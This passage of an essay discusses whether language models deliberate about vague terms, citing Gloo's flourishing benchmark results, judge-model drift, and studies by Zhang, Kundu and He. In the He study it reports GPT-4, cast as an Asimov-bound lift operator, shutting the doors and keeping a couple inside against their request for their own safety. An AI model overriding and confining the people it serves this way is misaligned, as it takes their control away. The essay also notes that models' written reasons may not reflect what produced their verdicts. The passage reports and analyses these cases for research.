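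Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) gives results for 36 models tested in June 2026. Every model scored lower on the Christian version of the test than on the general one, and the top scores fell from 83 or 84 to 78. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.5 Pro among the leaders on the general version but scoring only 70 on the Christian one. GPT-5 Mini lost only four points and tied for first on the Christian version with 78. Average scores fell by 30 points for faith but only 6 for health.

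Gloo concludes that current models have secular defaults. This is probably true, and it matters to a church that wants to use one for pastoral care. But part of the drop in scores comes from how the answers are marked. A model that gives sound advice on a household budget without mentioning stewardship loses marks on one version of the test but not on the other. The scores measure how well the answers fit each version's specification of flourishing, not which specification is better.

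A specification can also shift even when nobody has rewritten it. Gloo used the same judge models and settings in December 2025 and June 2026, but the judge for faith rated 24% of one model's answers on other subjects as relevant to faith in December and 39% in June. Gloo does not know why, but notes that the companies behind judge models can change them without its knowledge.

### Is this deliberation?

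These studies show that models apply vague words in fairly regular ways, that the wording and the choice of model affect the result, and that people can often narrow the range of readings. None of this requires a model to deliberate about an end. A coin-sorting machine that rejects bent pennies acts on one reading of "penny" without considering what a penny is. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the interpreting model only had to give probabilities for two answers. Training on human writing could make those probabilities sensible even if the model never compared one idea of humanity's good with another.

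The written reasons from Zhang and colleagues' judges look more like deliberation, because they include real considerations for and against a reading of "factual". In a case about home schooling, one judge wrote that a science curriculum without evolution contained nothing false, and another wrote that leaving out a central theory was itself inaccurate. But a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The judges were also interpreting a document for somebody else, whereas the teacher was working out what she wanted from her own holiday. Kundu and colleagues explicitly do not assume that chatbots have desires or goals.

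He and colleagues describe a case in which a model seems to revise its reading. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. After a passenger mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety. When the researchers later said some time had passed, it let the couple out, on the grounds that longer confinement might do more harm than good.

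GPT-4 may have come to a better view of what harm includes, or it may equally have kept the same view and estimated that the harm of confinement had grown, which would be ordinary means-end reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the facts fixed and point out that the model's reading of "harm" conflicts with another of its instructions, such as respecting people's freedom to leave. They could then see whether it proposes a narrower reading, gives a reason for it, and applies it in later cases where the old reading would be more convenient. Passing would not prove that the model deliberates as people do, but it would be better evidence than a consistent set of verdicts.
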